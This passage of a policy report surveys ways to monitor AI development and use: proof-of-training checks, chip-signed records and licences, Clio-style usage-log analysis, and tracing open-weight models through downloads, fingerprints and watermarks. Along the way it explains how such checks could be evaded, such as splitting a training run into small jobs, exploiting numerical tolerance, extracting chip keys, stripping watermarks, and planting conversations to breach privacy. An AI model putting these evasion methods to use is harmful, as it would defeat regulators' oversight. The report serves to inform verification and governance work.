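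The main obstacle is American opposition. The Trump administration argues that international regulation would slow innovation, and President Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax". Virkkunen is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU hopes that Democratic victories in the November midterm elections will make an agreement more likely. Without the United States, a monitoring body would have to rely on public information, satellite images and whatever American companies chose to share.

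The usual model for an international AI inspection body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks countries' declarations of nuclear material against inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. Ansari points out that the IAEA operates with the consent of its member states and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. AI inspectors would have a harder job because uranium leaves physical traces, whereas a developer can copy a trained model to another country in hours. Counting chips would be easier than tracking models, since only a few factories can make the most advanced chips.

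### Re-running part of a training run

Proof of learning, also known as proof of training, is a technical check that lets an outsider confirm that a developer trained a model as it claimed. It relies on checkpoints, the copies of a model's parameters that developers save during training in case something breaks.

1. At regular intervals, the developer saves a checkpoint and records which data it used since the last one.
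2. The developer calculates a fingerprint (a hash) of each checkpoint and sends it to the checker. Changing even one parameter would produce a different fingerprint, so the developer can't quietly replace a checkpoint later.
3. After training, the checker picks some intervals at random. The developer hands over the code, the data and the checkpoints from the start and end of each one.
4. The checker confirms that the fingerprints match, repeats the training for those intervals and compares the results with the developer's.

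The fingerprints reveal nothing useful about the model. Each checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B contains 810 gigabytes of parameters, at two bytes each, while a standard fingerprint is 32 bytes long.

The cost depends on how much training the checker repeats. Suppose the developer divides the run into 1,000 equal intervals and the checker repeats ten. This takes 1% of the original compute, or about 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% utilisation and a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, the repeated training would cost about $530,000. If the developer had falsified 100 of the 1,000 intervals, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Repeating 30 intervals would raise this to 96% and cost about $1.6 million. But if the developer had used forbidden data in only one interval, repeating 30 intervals would have a 3% chance of finding it.

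These figures assume that the checker can recognise a false result, which is difficult because repeating the same training rarely gives exactly the same parameters. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. If a machine keeps three significant figures, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thousands of chips can add numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences accumulate. The checker therefore has to accept results that are close but not identical, and a developer might be able to exploit this tolerance.

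Ansari judges these protocols to be at an early stage and gives no measured cost or error rate for them. Yonadav Shavit, who adapted the idea for regulators, wrote that secure and efficient versions still had to be developed. In Shavit's proposal, software in each chip would save the fingerprints automatically, and inspectors would check the logs of a random sample of chips. This would help inspectors find undeclared runs, because any chip used in one would have a log of it. The developer and the inspectors would repeat the training on a neutral cluster that both trust, so that the data and the model would not leave it. Cryptographers can in principle prove that a computation took place without revealing its inputs, but Shavit considered such proofs too inefficient for runs of this size.

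### Records signed by chips

A chip could also produce evidence of how it was used. Nvidia's H100 contains a secret key fused in by the manufacturer, and a protected area that isolates code and data from the machine's owner. The chip can calculate a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and sign that fingerprint with a key that only the chip holds. A regulator could check the signature without seeing the software, much as a bank terminal checks a payment card. With further development, such records could show that a company ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, that it didn't train on a banned dataset, or that its total compute stayed below a threshold.

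According to Ansari, as of April 2026 this protection did not work for jobs that ran on several chips together, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support them. Until that support arrives, signed records suit a small test on one chip better than a training run on thousands. Security is also a concern, because researchers have repeatedly broken into the protected areas of Intel's processors, in some cases by disturbing the voltage. A regulator would also have to trust the manufacturer, since a company that controls the keys could sign a false record. This could be a serious problem between rival countries that make their own chips.

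A more ambitious design called FlexHEG would add a separate "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure. It would monitor every instruction and all data going to and from the chip, and erase its secrets if anyone opened the enclosure. It could also keep a running total of computation, which might show that a company had no spare capacity for an undeclared job. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible but expect strong physical security to take several years. They have not published an estimate of how much the monitoring would slow the chip.

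Other designs would require each chip to renew a digital licence. In one, 10,000 small security blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would check the licence. Together they would use 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. The blocks would therefore take up little space, but Ansari doubts that blocks this small can also hold the circuits needed to resist tampering.

### How ready the methods are

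Ansari rates each method on a four-level scale. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist, and "near-term" means that engineers could build the method without fundamental research. A method that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" method has no clear route to becoming real. The table gives the ratings for the six verification methods.

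| Method | What a checker could confirm | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | That buildings and chips match what the company declared | Currently deployable |
| Chip licences that an authority renews remotely | That a chip has current authorisation | Near-term using existing security features; requires R&D to withstand a hostile state |
| Signed records from a chip's protected area | Which software the chip ran | Requires R&D |
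| Proof of training | That the developer trained the model as described | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor | How much a chip computed, and which data it used | Requires R&D |
| Shared control of training runs | That every required party approved a run before it began | Speculative |

The rating for physical inspection needs a qualification. Inspectors can already enter a data centre and count its chips, but the strictest AI audits, as defined by Miles Brundage and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, would also include short-notice inspections, destructive tests on hardware samples and continuous monitoring for active deception. Brundage and colleagues do not consider such audits feasible yet. A government that wants results soon would do better to combine ordinary inspections with billing and power records than to wait for new chips.

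### Developers that do not cooperate

Most of these checks require the developer to act, often before anyone suspects a problem. The table shows what could still be checked if the developer refused.

| Check | What the developer must do | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary audit | Admit the auditors and open its records | No audit takes place |
| Audit or information request backed by law | The same, or answer the questions | The state can impose penalties but may still lack the facts |
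| Proof of training | Save checkpoints and fingerprints during training | Nobody can reconstruct them afterwards |
| Signed chip records | Run its work in protected mode | The records are missing, which officials notice only if they know about the chip |
| Whistleblower channel | Nothing | Employees can still report |
| Cloud billing records | Nothing, if it rents its chips | The provider still has them |
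| Satellite images | Nothing | Analysts can still estimate a site's capacity |

When a company refuses to cooperate, the remaining sources show how much computing it can do but, apart from whistleblowers, very little about what the computing is for. Classifying workloads by their power use could help show this if someone outside the company controlled the power meter. Infrared images can also reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. These technical checks would not show what a model can do or which data it was trained on, so a regulator would use them mainly to decide whom to question.

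A determined developer could still try to make a large run look like many small ones. Ansari cites a RAND analysis that uses the example of BLOOM, an open-weight language model trained with about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. In theory, BLOOM's developers could have hidden the run by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. On H100s at 40% utilisation, each job would take about 7,000 chip-hours, too little to stand out among a large provider's customers. Hiding a run of 10²⁶ FLOP this way would take 10,000 jobs, and the chips would have to exchange results across providers without anyone connecting the accounts.

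How strong the technical checks need to be depends on who might cheat. Ansari expects ordinary companies to attack mainly the software, for example by altering the programs that control a chip, and existing security features can largely address this. Well-funded groups might extract a chip's keys by measuring its power use. A state could open a chip and edit its circuits, but it could not realistically do this to thousands of chips, so the greater danger is a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture. Ansari therefore recommends hardware that shows evidence of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, over hardware that nobody can break. A broken seal gives an inspector good grounds to demand an explanation, even though it does not show what the company ran on the chip.

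## Usage logs kept by developers and platforms

The best evidence of what people use AI models for is in usage logs, the requests and replies that a service stores. Power meters and chip records can show that a company ran a model, but not for what purpose. A large service handles millions of messages a day, far more than its staff could read, and many contain details about users' health, work or relationships. Some developers therefore have AI models read the logs and report only general patterns.

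### How Clio sorts conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built for this purpose and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. The system works in six steps.

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted help with. Its instructions are to leave out private details. Ordinary software records simpler features, such as the number of messages.
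2. Another model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the answers into groups. It assigns each answer to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
4. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
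5. Claude reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
6. Claude rates how private each description is, and the system removes any group whose description could still identify someone.

Clio then arranges the groups under broader headings. For example, one user in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, asked how to reduce the load on a graphics chip while training a language model. Clio put the request in a group about technical guidance on language models, under a heading for explaining concepts and solving problems. Analysts see the titles, descriptions and counts, but not the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81.

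### How accurate the categories are

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages whose topics they already knew. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects such as drug manufacturing, partly because some of the categories overlapped.

Staff also compared 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors occurred in long conversations about several topics, where the summaries left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. This could make misuse look more common than it is. The main test was probably too easy, because Claude wrote each artificial conversation to fit a category and then had to identify that category.

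The results also depend on how researchers word their questions. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a criticism of Claude in every conversation, Claude will find one even where it behaved well, so almost every conversation would appear to have had a problem. Offering "nothing notable" as an answer helps, but a badly worded question is hard to detect when nobody can read the conversations behind a strange result.

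### Testing the privacy protections

Clio counts information as private if it could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation, such as a business with 15 staff. Tamkin and colleagues measured how often private information remained at each stage for 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the original conversations contained some, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. A Claude model did the rating. It had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but it could miss the same private information as the Claude models that wrote the summaries.

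In 2026 Anthropic commissioned an outside test before publishing results from a pilot with independent researchers. A team at Imperial College London, given two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, failed to identify users from the group descriptions. But it linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group.

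Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) argue that this audit assumed too weak an attacker. Using a local copy of Clio and artificial medical conversations, they showed that an attacker who planted conversations in the data could defeat all the protections at once. Under the most favourable conditions, the attacker could learn the target's illness from the published descriptions in more than half of cases. The automated privacy check missed major leaks.

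Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It publishes the sampling dates only after a study. The random sample would have to include both the planted conversations and the target's, and the planted ones would have to pass staff review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher on a study, or an acquaintance, may know its design in advance, and that malicious actors already run many automated accounts.

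Random sampling protects users well in a small, one-off study, but less well when a company samples continuously. If a service samples one conversation in 1,000, someone who has 1,000 conversations has a 63% chance of having at least one sampled.

### Differential privacy

Clio's protections rest on tests that found no leaks. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the published results would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. Let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one person's records, and let M be the procedure that turns data into published results. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible set of results S,

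P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 0.1, including a person's data can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely. If ε is 1, the limit is about 2.7 times.

A company can meet this condition for a simple count by adding random noise. Suppose 1,000 conversations in a sample concern bankruptcy, and each person contributes at most one. With ε = 1, the standard method changes the count by one on average, which hardly matters to a researcher. If each person can contribute up to 20 conversations, the average change rises to 20. That is 2% of 1,000, but it would make a count of 25 almost useless.

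Discarding small groups gives no such guarantee. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, a company reports that users showed low frustration in 70% of 100 conversations and medium frustration in 29%. It hides the "high" category because it is too small, but anyone can work out by subtraction that it contains one conversation. Adding noise to the figures would make that subtraction unreliable. Anthropic treats such an inference as a privacy harm only if it helps reveal something about an identifiable person, group or organisation.

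Text is much harder to protect than counts. Tamkin and colleagues chose not to use differential privacy because Clio writes detailed descriptions, and there is no obvious way to add noise to a sentence. URANIA, a system from Google researchers, instead uses noisy counts to choose keywords for each group, then writes the description from the keywords alone. Its differential privacy guarantee holds even if an attacker has planted other conversations in the data. Clio lacks this protection, a weakness that Annamalai and colleagues exploited. The guarantee usually means less detail, but it seems worth that loss for tables of counts that anyone can download.

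### Why rare uses disappear

Suppose that one in 100,000 conversations with a chatbot involves a particular dangerous use. A random sample of a million conversations would contain about ten examples:

1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10.

If the company suppresses groups with fewer than 25 conversations, this use will not appear in the results. The algorithm might also place the ten conversations in a larger group with a harmless title. A sample of 2.5 million would contain 25 examples on average, but random variation would leave it below the minimum about half the time. The company would need about 3.5 million conversations for a 95% chance of reaching the minimum, and more if a few accounts produced most of the examples.

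The number of people affected could still be large. If the service handled a billion conversations a month, this use would occur 10,000 times a month. Raising the minimum group size to 100 would protect users better, but finding this use would then require a sample of more than 10 million conversations.

Anthropic avoids this problem in its own safety investigations by switching off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check. It can therefore find much rarer misuse than its published studies reveal, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and banned them. Even in this mode, Clio looks for patterns across conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues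 say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

### What the main studies found

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. The January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) added Claude's own judgements of how complex each task was, how much autonomy the user gave Claude and whether Claude succeeded. The March edition covered a million conversations from a week in February. According to the trade publication PPC Land, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after accounting for the task, model and country.

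The latest edition, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), replaced one-week samples with continuous sampling. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sample from that week alone would have greatly exaggerated how often people ask about tax.

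The June edition also shows why counting conversations is becoming less informative. When people wanted a blog post or article, the median conversation in Claude's chat and Cowork products took 13 rounds of messages. The median session in Claude Code, a tool for delegating work to an AI agent, contained one human prompt. Each counts as one conversation, though the AI may do far more of the work in the Claude Code session.

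Anthropic has since published a narrower study of scientific research, which examined 207,049 sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code involved analysing data. Anthropic estimates that this work takes up only 27.6% of researchers' time, so usage logs are a poor guide to how scientists divide their working day.

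OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), written with the economist David Deming, used automated classifiers to categorize about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%. Requests for practical guidance, information and help with writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, while programming made up only 4.2% of messages.

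Microsoft estimates how many people use AI in each country from data on devices that run its software, adjusting for other operating systems, internet access and population. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that 16.3% of people worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025, with 64% in the United Arab Emirates and 28.3% in the United States. These figures allow comparisons between countries but do not show what people use AI for. The adjustments matter most where few people own a Windows computer, so the estimates for poorer countries are probably the least certain.

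OpenRouter passes requests to hundreds of models from different developers, so it can compare rival models directly. *State of AI* (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens and found that programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the study. OpenRouter wrote it with Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in the company and benefits if OpenRouter's traffic seems to represent the whole market. That is a good reason to be sceptical of broad conclusions about the market, but less so of the relative shares of models on OpenRouter.

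Programming's share of use ranges from 4.2% to more than half, but these figures need not conflict. If 5 out of 100 requests concern programming, and each uses 20 times as many tokens as each of the others, programming accounts for 5% of requests and 51% of tokens. OpenRouter's customers also include many software developers, whereas most ChatGPT users are members of the public.

| Study | Data | Period | Important gaps |
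|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Index, March 2026 | 1 million conversations | 5–12 February 2026 | Claude on other companies' platforms; rival services |
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | About 1.1 million conversations | May 2024 to June 2025 | Business accounts; programming interface; rival services |
| *Global AI Adoption in 2025* | Adjusted device data | July to December 2025 | What people use AI for |
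| *State of AI* | More than 100 trillion tokens | To November 2025 | Customers who go directly to a developer |

User totals are larger but even less detailed. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, and Google reported more than 750 million monthly users of its Gemini app the same month. These totals are not directly comparable, because someone who uses a chatbot once a month counts towards a monthly total but is missing from most weekly ones. Adding them would double-count the many people who use both products.

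### Whose use is missing

Developers can't study conversations from companies with zero-data-retention contracts, because they don't store them. They often exclude other business customers because contracts and confidentiality limit what they may do with the data. Tamkin and colleagues left all business accounts out of their published results, and OpenAI's study covered only consumer plans. Hospitals, banks and law firms are likely to have business accounts, so the studies probably miss much of the use that matters most to regulators.

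The Economic Index includes Anthropic's programming interface, but only requests that reach Anthropic directly. Requests made to Claude through Amazon's Bedrock stay with Amazon. Even when a request reaches the developer, its purpose may be unclear. A request to summarise a page of text could come from a student's study app or from an insurer deciding whether to pay a claim.

No developer can see its rivals' logs. If half of the programmers who use Claude moved to another service, Anthropic's logs would show less programming even though those programmers were using AI as much as before. Combining logs from several companies would solve this, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index found that usage is among the subjects companies disclose least about.

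### Letting outsiders choose the questions

In the pilot that the Imperial team audited, Anthropic (2026) let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of Claude. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that more than half of conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save users more time.

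The researchers could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. Anthropic could review their work only for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information, and details that would help people break its rules. It altered or removed less than 5% of the groups in each study, mainly those describing how users got around safeguards, and told the researchers why. These are strong terms for a voluntary scheme, but Anthropic chose the partners, paid for the analysis and could decline to repeat the exercise.

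The researchers couldn't see the conversations in Claude's logs, so they first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check Claude's answers against the text. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than the logs, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on the logs. Anthropic removed one question from Oxford's results because of a suspected wording error. Letting a few vetted researchers read a small sample of conversations in a secure room, with users' consent, would catch more of these errors.

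In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) propose that regulators require AI companies to give vetted researchers access. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires this of the largest online platforms and search engines. A similar rule for AI would let an independent body, rather than the company, decide who qualifies. It would also let researchers study a company even if it objected.

### What governments could ask for

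*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes connecting information about which products and industries use a model, what people do with those products, and what effects follow. Each kind has limited value on its own. For example, regulators might learn that many employers use the same model, or that an applicant has complained about a hiring tool. If they could connect these facts, they could check whether the same fault affects applicants at other employers.

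The table summarises the data that Stein and colleagues suggest governments could start asking for. Hosts are the companies that run a model and receive the requests sent to it.

| Data | Usual source | Possible benefit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume of use | Hosts | Shows how fast AI is spreading | Gives little detail; a survey may be enough |
| Use by industry | Hosts | Shows where critical sectors depend on AI | Could reveal gaps in the market |
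| Use by location | Hosts | Allows comparison with regional economic data | Could reveal gaps in the market |
| Minutes of downtime | Hosts | Helps limit harm from outages | Customers already demand reliable service |
| Intended purpose, such as screening job applicants | Makers of applications | Helps regulators set priorities | Could reveal gaps in the market |
| Use of tools such as web browsers | Makers of applications | Indicates how independently AI can act | The choice of tools may be a trade secret |
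| Anonymised conversations, with consent | Makers of applications | Supports research on problems such as overreliance | Privacy; people who consent may be unusual |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | Companies or outside observers | Measures misuse and how well safeguards work | Companies may look less hard for misuse |
| Incidents | Companies or outside observers | Helps prevent repeated failures | Cost, and disagreement over what counts |

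A serious drawback of misuse statistics is that they depend on how well a company detects misuse as well as how much occurs. If one company closes 10,000 accounts for fraud and another closes 100, the first may have more fraudsters or a better detection team. The figures would be easier to interpret if companies also published how many accounts they examined and how they chose them.

Adding up the figures is also difficult because two companies may report the same requests. If a legal research product sends a million requests to a model on Amazon's Bedrock, and both Amazon and the product's maker report them, a simple sum would count two million. A statistical office could take the volume from hosts and the purposes from makers of applications, but it would need a common identifier for each product to match them. Pratt and Tanjaya propose a similar division of work in *Documenting the Impacts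 of Foundation Models*, written for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups. They suggest that makers of applications may be well placed to collect usage information, and model developers better suited to combine and publish it.

Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that developers were sharing usage information, though they thought Anthropic's early reports were a good start. One reason was that nobody had agreed who should collect which data, so each company could say it was another's responsibility. They recommend common standards, data-sharing contracts, legal protection for researchers and tools that let users donate their conversations. They also recommend that policymakers add rules where companies' interests conflict with the public's. Usage data seems a clear example, because a company bears the cost and legal risk of disclosure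 while most of the benefit goes to others.

The most direct way for governments to get usage data would be to require companies to supply it. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to supply specific data, and the office already receives anonymised payment data from card companies. Stein and colleagues suggest both as templates for AI. Voluntary requests are quicker and more flexible, but the most cooperative companies may supply most of the data. A compulsory survey could require every company to use the same definitions of a user, a request and an industry, but it would work only if officials knew enough about the technology to ask precise questions.

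### Privacy, surveillance and trade secrets

The privacy objection is much stronger for some of the data in the table than for the rest. Total requests, downtime and use by industry contain no personal information as long as each category covers enough customers. Conversations can reveal a great deal even without names, and asking users for consent does not fully solve the problem, because they may paste in a colleague's email or describe a friend's illness. Governments do not need the conversations to produce most economic statistics.

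Surveillance is a more serious concern, because the danger can come from the government. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of conversations would limit political freedom, especially as some governments become more authoritarian. They compare it to the much-criticised proposal to scan people's WhatsApp messages. They also mention the alternative of monitoring only businesses that use autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries, so that private conversations would not be scanned.

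Having the company analyse its logs and send officials only totals would remove much, but not all, of the danger. Anthropic's safety investigations show that the same software can trace a pattern back to individual accounts, so the protection in its published studies depends partly on policy, which can change. In 2024 Tamkin and colleagues listed the lack of geographical analysis among Clio's safeguards, but Anthropic's Economic Index website now shows how people use Claude in every US state. State-level figures are unlikely to expose anyone, but a government could press for figures on much smaller areas or for a list of users who discuss a certain subject. A law that requires statistics should therefore forbid using them to investigate individuals and set minimum group sizes that officials cannot waive.

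Companies' commercial objection is strongest for detailed figures. If a developer reported that use of its model by dentists in Spain had tripled, competitors would know where to send their sales staff. Stein and colleagues reply that publishing some of this information could encourage useful competition. They also warn that commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety in other industries where governments promised full confidentiality.

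Statistical offices usually protect businesses by publishing combined totals, but this works poorly when a total covers only a few companies. If only two developers served Spanish dentists, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. The office would have to use broader categories, such as healthcare in southern Europe, or delay publication until the figures had lost most of their commercial value. A regulator could still receive the detailed figures in confidence and notice if many clinics depended on one model.

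## Traces of open-weight models, products and agents

When people run an open-weight model on their own or rented machines, its developer gets no usage logs, because the downloaded files don't send information back. A compute provider's billing records don't show which model was run either. Outsiders can still study download counts, people's descriptions of modified copies, similarities between models, and the text and web traffic that models produce.

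### Counting downloads

Hugging Face is the main place to publish and download open-weight models. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models there from November 2023 to March 2026, partly to encourage investment in open models. They counted 1.15 billion downloads of models from Chinese organisations, 723 million from American ones and 163 million from European ones. Chinese models took the lead in the summer of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million downloads, almost half the total, and Meta's Llama had 476 million.

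Download counts are a poor measure of use. Every request for a model's files counts as a download, so an automated software test that fetches the same model 1,000 times adds 1,000 downloads, while a company that downloads a model once and copies it to 1,000 servers adds only one. Small models are convenient for tests, which may help explain why models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as all the tracked models of Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI and three Chinese developers combined.

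Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) could correct for some of this in *Economies of Open Intelligence* because several of them work at Hugging Face and had access to its internal records. They counted one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. Old models still had implausibly high totals. For example, the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, have automated tests that download OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses. Longpre and colleagues therefore made a second count of only the downloads in each model's first year. This removes much of the automatic traffic, but also any real use of older models.

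The two studies give very different national shares.

| | Lambert and Brand | Longpre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | About 1,500 leading language models | Models of all kinds, including image generators |
| Period | November 2023 to March 2026 | Models created between August 2024 and August 2025 |
| China | 56% | 17% |
| United States | 36% | 16% |
| Europe | 8% | About 5% |
| Unaffiliated users and international online groups | Not covered | 58% |

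Much of the difference comes from whom the studies credit with downloads. In the second study, the most popular publisher of that year's models was lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of downloads, ahead of DeepSeek with 9.6% and Qwen with 4.6%. Lmstudio-community republishes other developers' models in formats that suit personal computers. Longpre and colleagues sometimes credit such downloads to the original developer instead, which is better for a regulator who wants to know how far a fault in one model could spread.

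Both studies found that China's share was growing at the expense of large American companies. Lambert and Brand found the same trend on OpenRouter, where Chinese models processed 72.7% of the tokens among the ten most-used open models in January 2026. The leading developers there were DeepSeek and Xiaomi, although Qwen was the most downloaded family.

### Family trees of modified models

People often publish modified versions of a model, and others modify those in turn. A model's Hugging Face page can include a tag showing which model it was modified from, so researchers can draw a family tree. Using these tags, Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new modified models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Spam distorted the data for at least one month, even though Lambert and Brand excluded models with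 five or fewer downloads.

The tags depend on what publishers choose to declare. Longpre and colleagues hired people to research 2,875 of the most popular models because Hugging Face's own data often lacked details such as a model's ancestry. Gaps add up over generations, so if publishers name the parent 90% of the time, researchers can trace only 73% of great-grandchildren back to the original model (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). Creation dates don't always help either, because Hugging Face gives the same date to every model uploaded before it began recording them, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models.

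### Inferring ancestry from the model itself

If the tag is missing or false, an investigator can compare the two models' parameters. Training normally starts from random numbers, so separately trained models have unrelated parameters, even if their designs are identical. Further training usually changes each parameter only slightly. A strong correlation between matching layers is therefore good evidence of common ancestry, though it may not show which model came first. The investigator needs both models' files, so this method doesn't work on a product that only returns answers.

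In that case, the investigator can send both models the same prompts and count how often they choose the same next word. If they agree much more often than unrelated models do, one probably descends from the other. In 2025 Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena tried this test on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Of the models that the test identified as descendants, 90–95% were, and it found 80–90% of all descendants. A search through thousands of unrelated models would produce more false matches, because each comparison is another chance of a coincidence. Distillation can also make two models agree even though they share no parameters.

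Before release, a developer can also add a fingerprint by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. The developer can later try the prompt on products that might contain the model. Further training, compression or merging with another model can weaken or remove the fingerprint, and can also make the other comparisons less reliable. A match is therefore much stronger evidence than the lack of one, especially if someone had a reason to hide the model's origin.

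Watermarks identify a model's output rather than the model. In a scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the software that runs the model uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before each new token, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green one. Someone with the key can then detect the watermark by counting the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, a human text of T tokens should contain about T/2 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √T/2. For 200 tokens, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above the average, and only about one in 100 million human texts would reach it by chance. In a text of only 20 tokens, the same proportion is 14 green tokens, and about 6% of human texts would have at least that many.

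Rewriting the text can remove the watermark. The scheme also works poorly for open-weight models, because users run the models with their own software and can leave the watermark out.

### Tracing models inside products

Most firms that buy an AI product can't run tests like these, so they depend on what the supplier tells them. The simplest record is a declaration of the model and its version, but it can quickly become outdated. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nine let customers choose among models from different providers. HubSpot's agents choose among OpenAI's models automatically. An investigator who wants to know which model a firm used to reject a job applicant in March would need a dated record of each change of model.

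Software companies already list the components of their products in software bills of materials. If someone discovers a flaw in a common piece of code, security teams search these lists for products that contain it. The lists could also include each model's name, version, supplier and parent. A hash of the model's file would confirm that a product contains an exact copy, but it would not match a modified one. Like Hugging Face's tags, the list depends on suppliers providing accurate and complete information.

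The EU requires model developers to pass documentation to downstream developers. This helps product makers understand the models they use, but it doesn't give the model's developer or a regulator a list of products that contain the model. Many open-weight models are exempt, even though their developers know the least about who uses them. Voluntary documentation has also declined. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. China requires products to display the name of the model they use, which is a simpler way to link products to models.

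### Looking for AI-written text in government documents

A model's output can reveal its use even if nobody declares it. In a July 2026 pilot study, *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan looked for AI-written text in 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. One reason to look for it is that the US government's inventory of its AI uses exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

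Atkinson and O'Bryan used Pangram, a commercial detector that divides a document into sections and estimates what fraction of the text is AI-generated. To check for false alarms, they included documents from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Pangram's maker partly funded the study. The table shows the average share of each document that Pangram flagged.

| Source | 2021 | Early 2026 (95% interval) | Documents in 2026 |
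|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, a Chinese military newspaper | 0% | 14% (9–21%) | 100 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | 1% | 13% (7–19%) | 100 |
| China's science ministry | 0% | 11% (2–21%) | 42 |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 0% | 10% (4–17%) | 35 |
| News from DARPA, a US military research agency | 0% | 8% (0–20%) | 13 |
| US Federal Register | 0% | 1% (0–3%) | 86 |
| China's State Council | 0% | 1% (0–2%) | 19 |
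| Official Chinese policy commentary | 0% | 1% (0–2%) | 100 |
| Other Chinese ministries | 0% | 0% (0–1%) | 65 |
| White House science office | 0% | 0% (0–0%) | 5 |

The increase is statistically significant for the first four sources. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest that AI-written text appears closer to policymaking in China than in the United States. The table gives only weak support for this, because *PLA Daily* has the highest score and the State Council's own documents score close to zero. The White House result is also less certain than its zero-width interval suggests. All five documents scored zero, but that would happen about 8% of the time even if 40% of the office's documents contained AI-written text (0.6⁵ ≈ 8%).

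### How false positives limit the estimate

Let u be the true share of AI-written text, s the share of it that the detector catches, and f the share of human text that it wrongly flags. The detector will then flag

us + (1 − u)f

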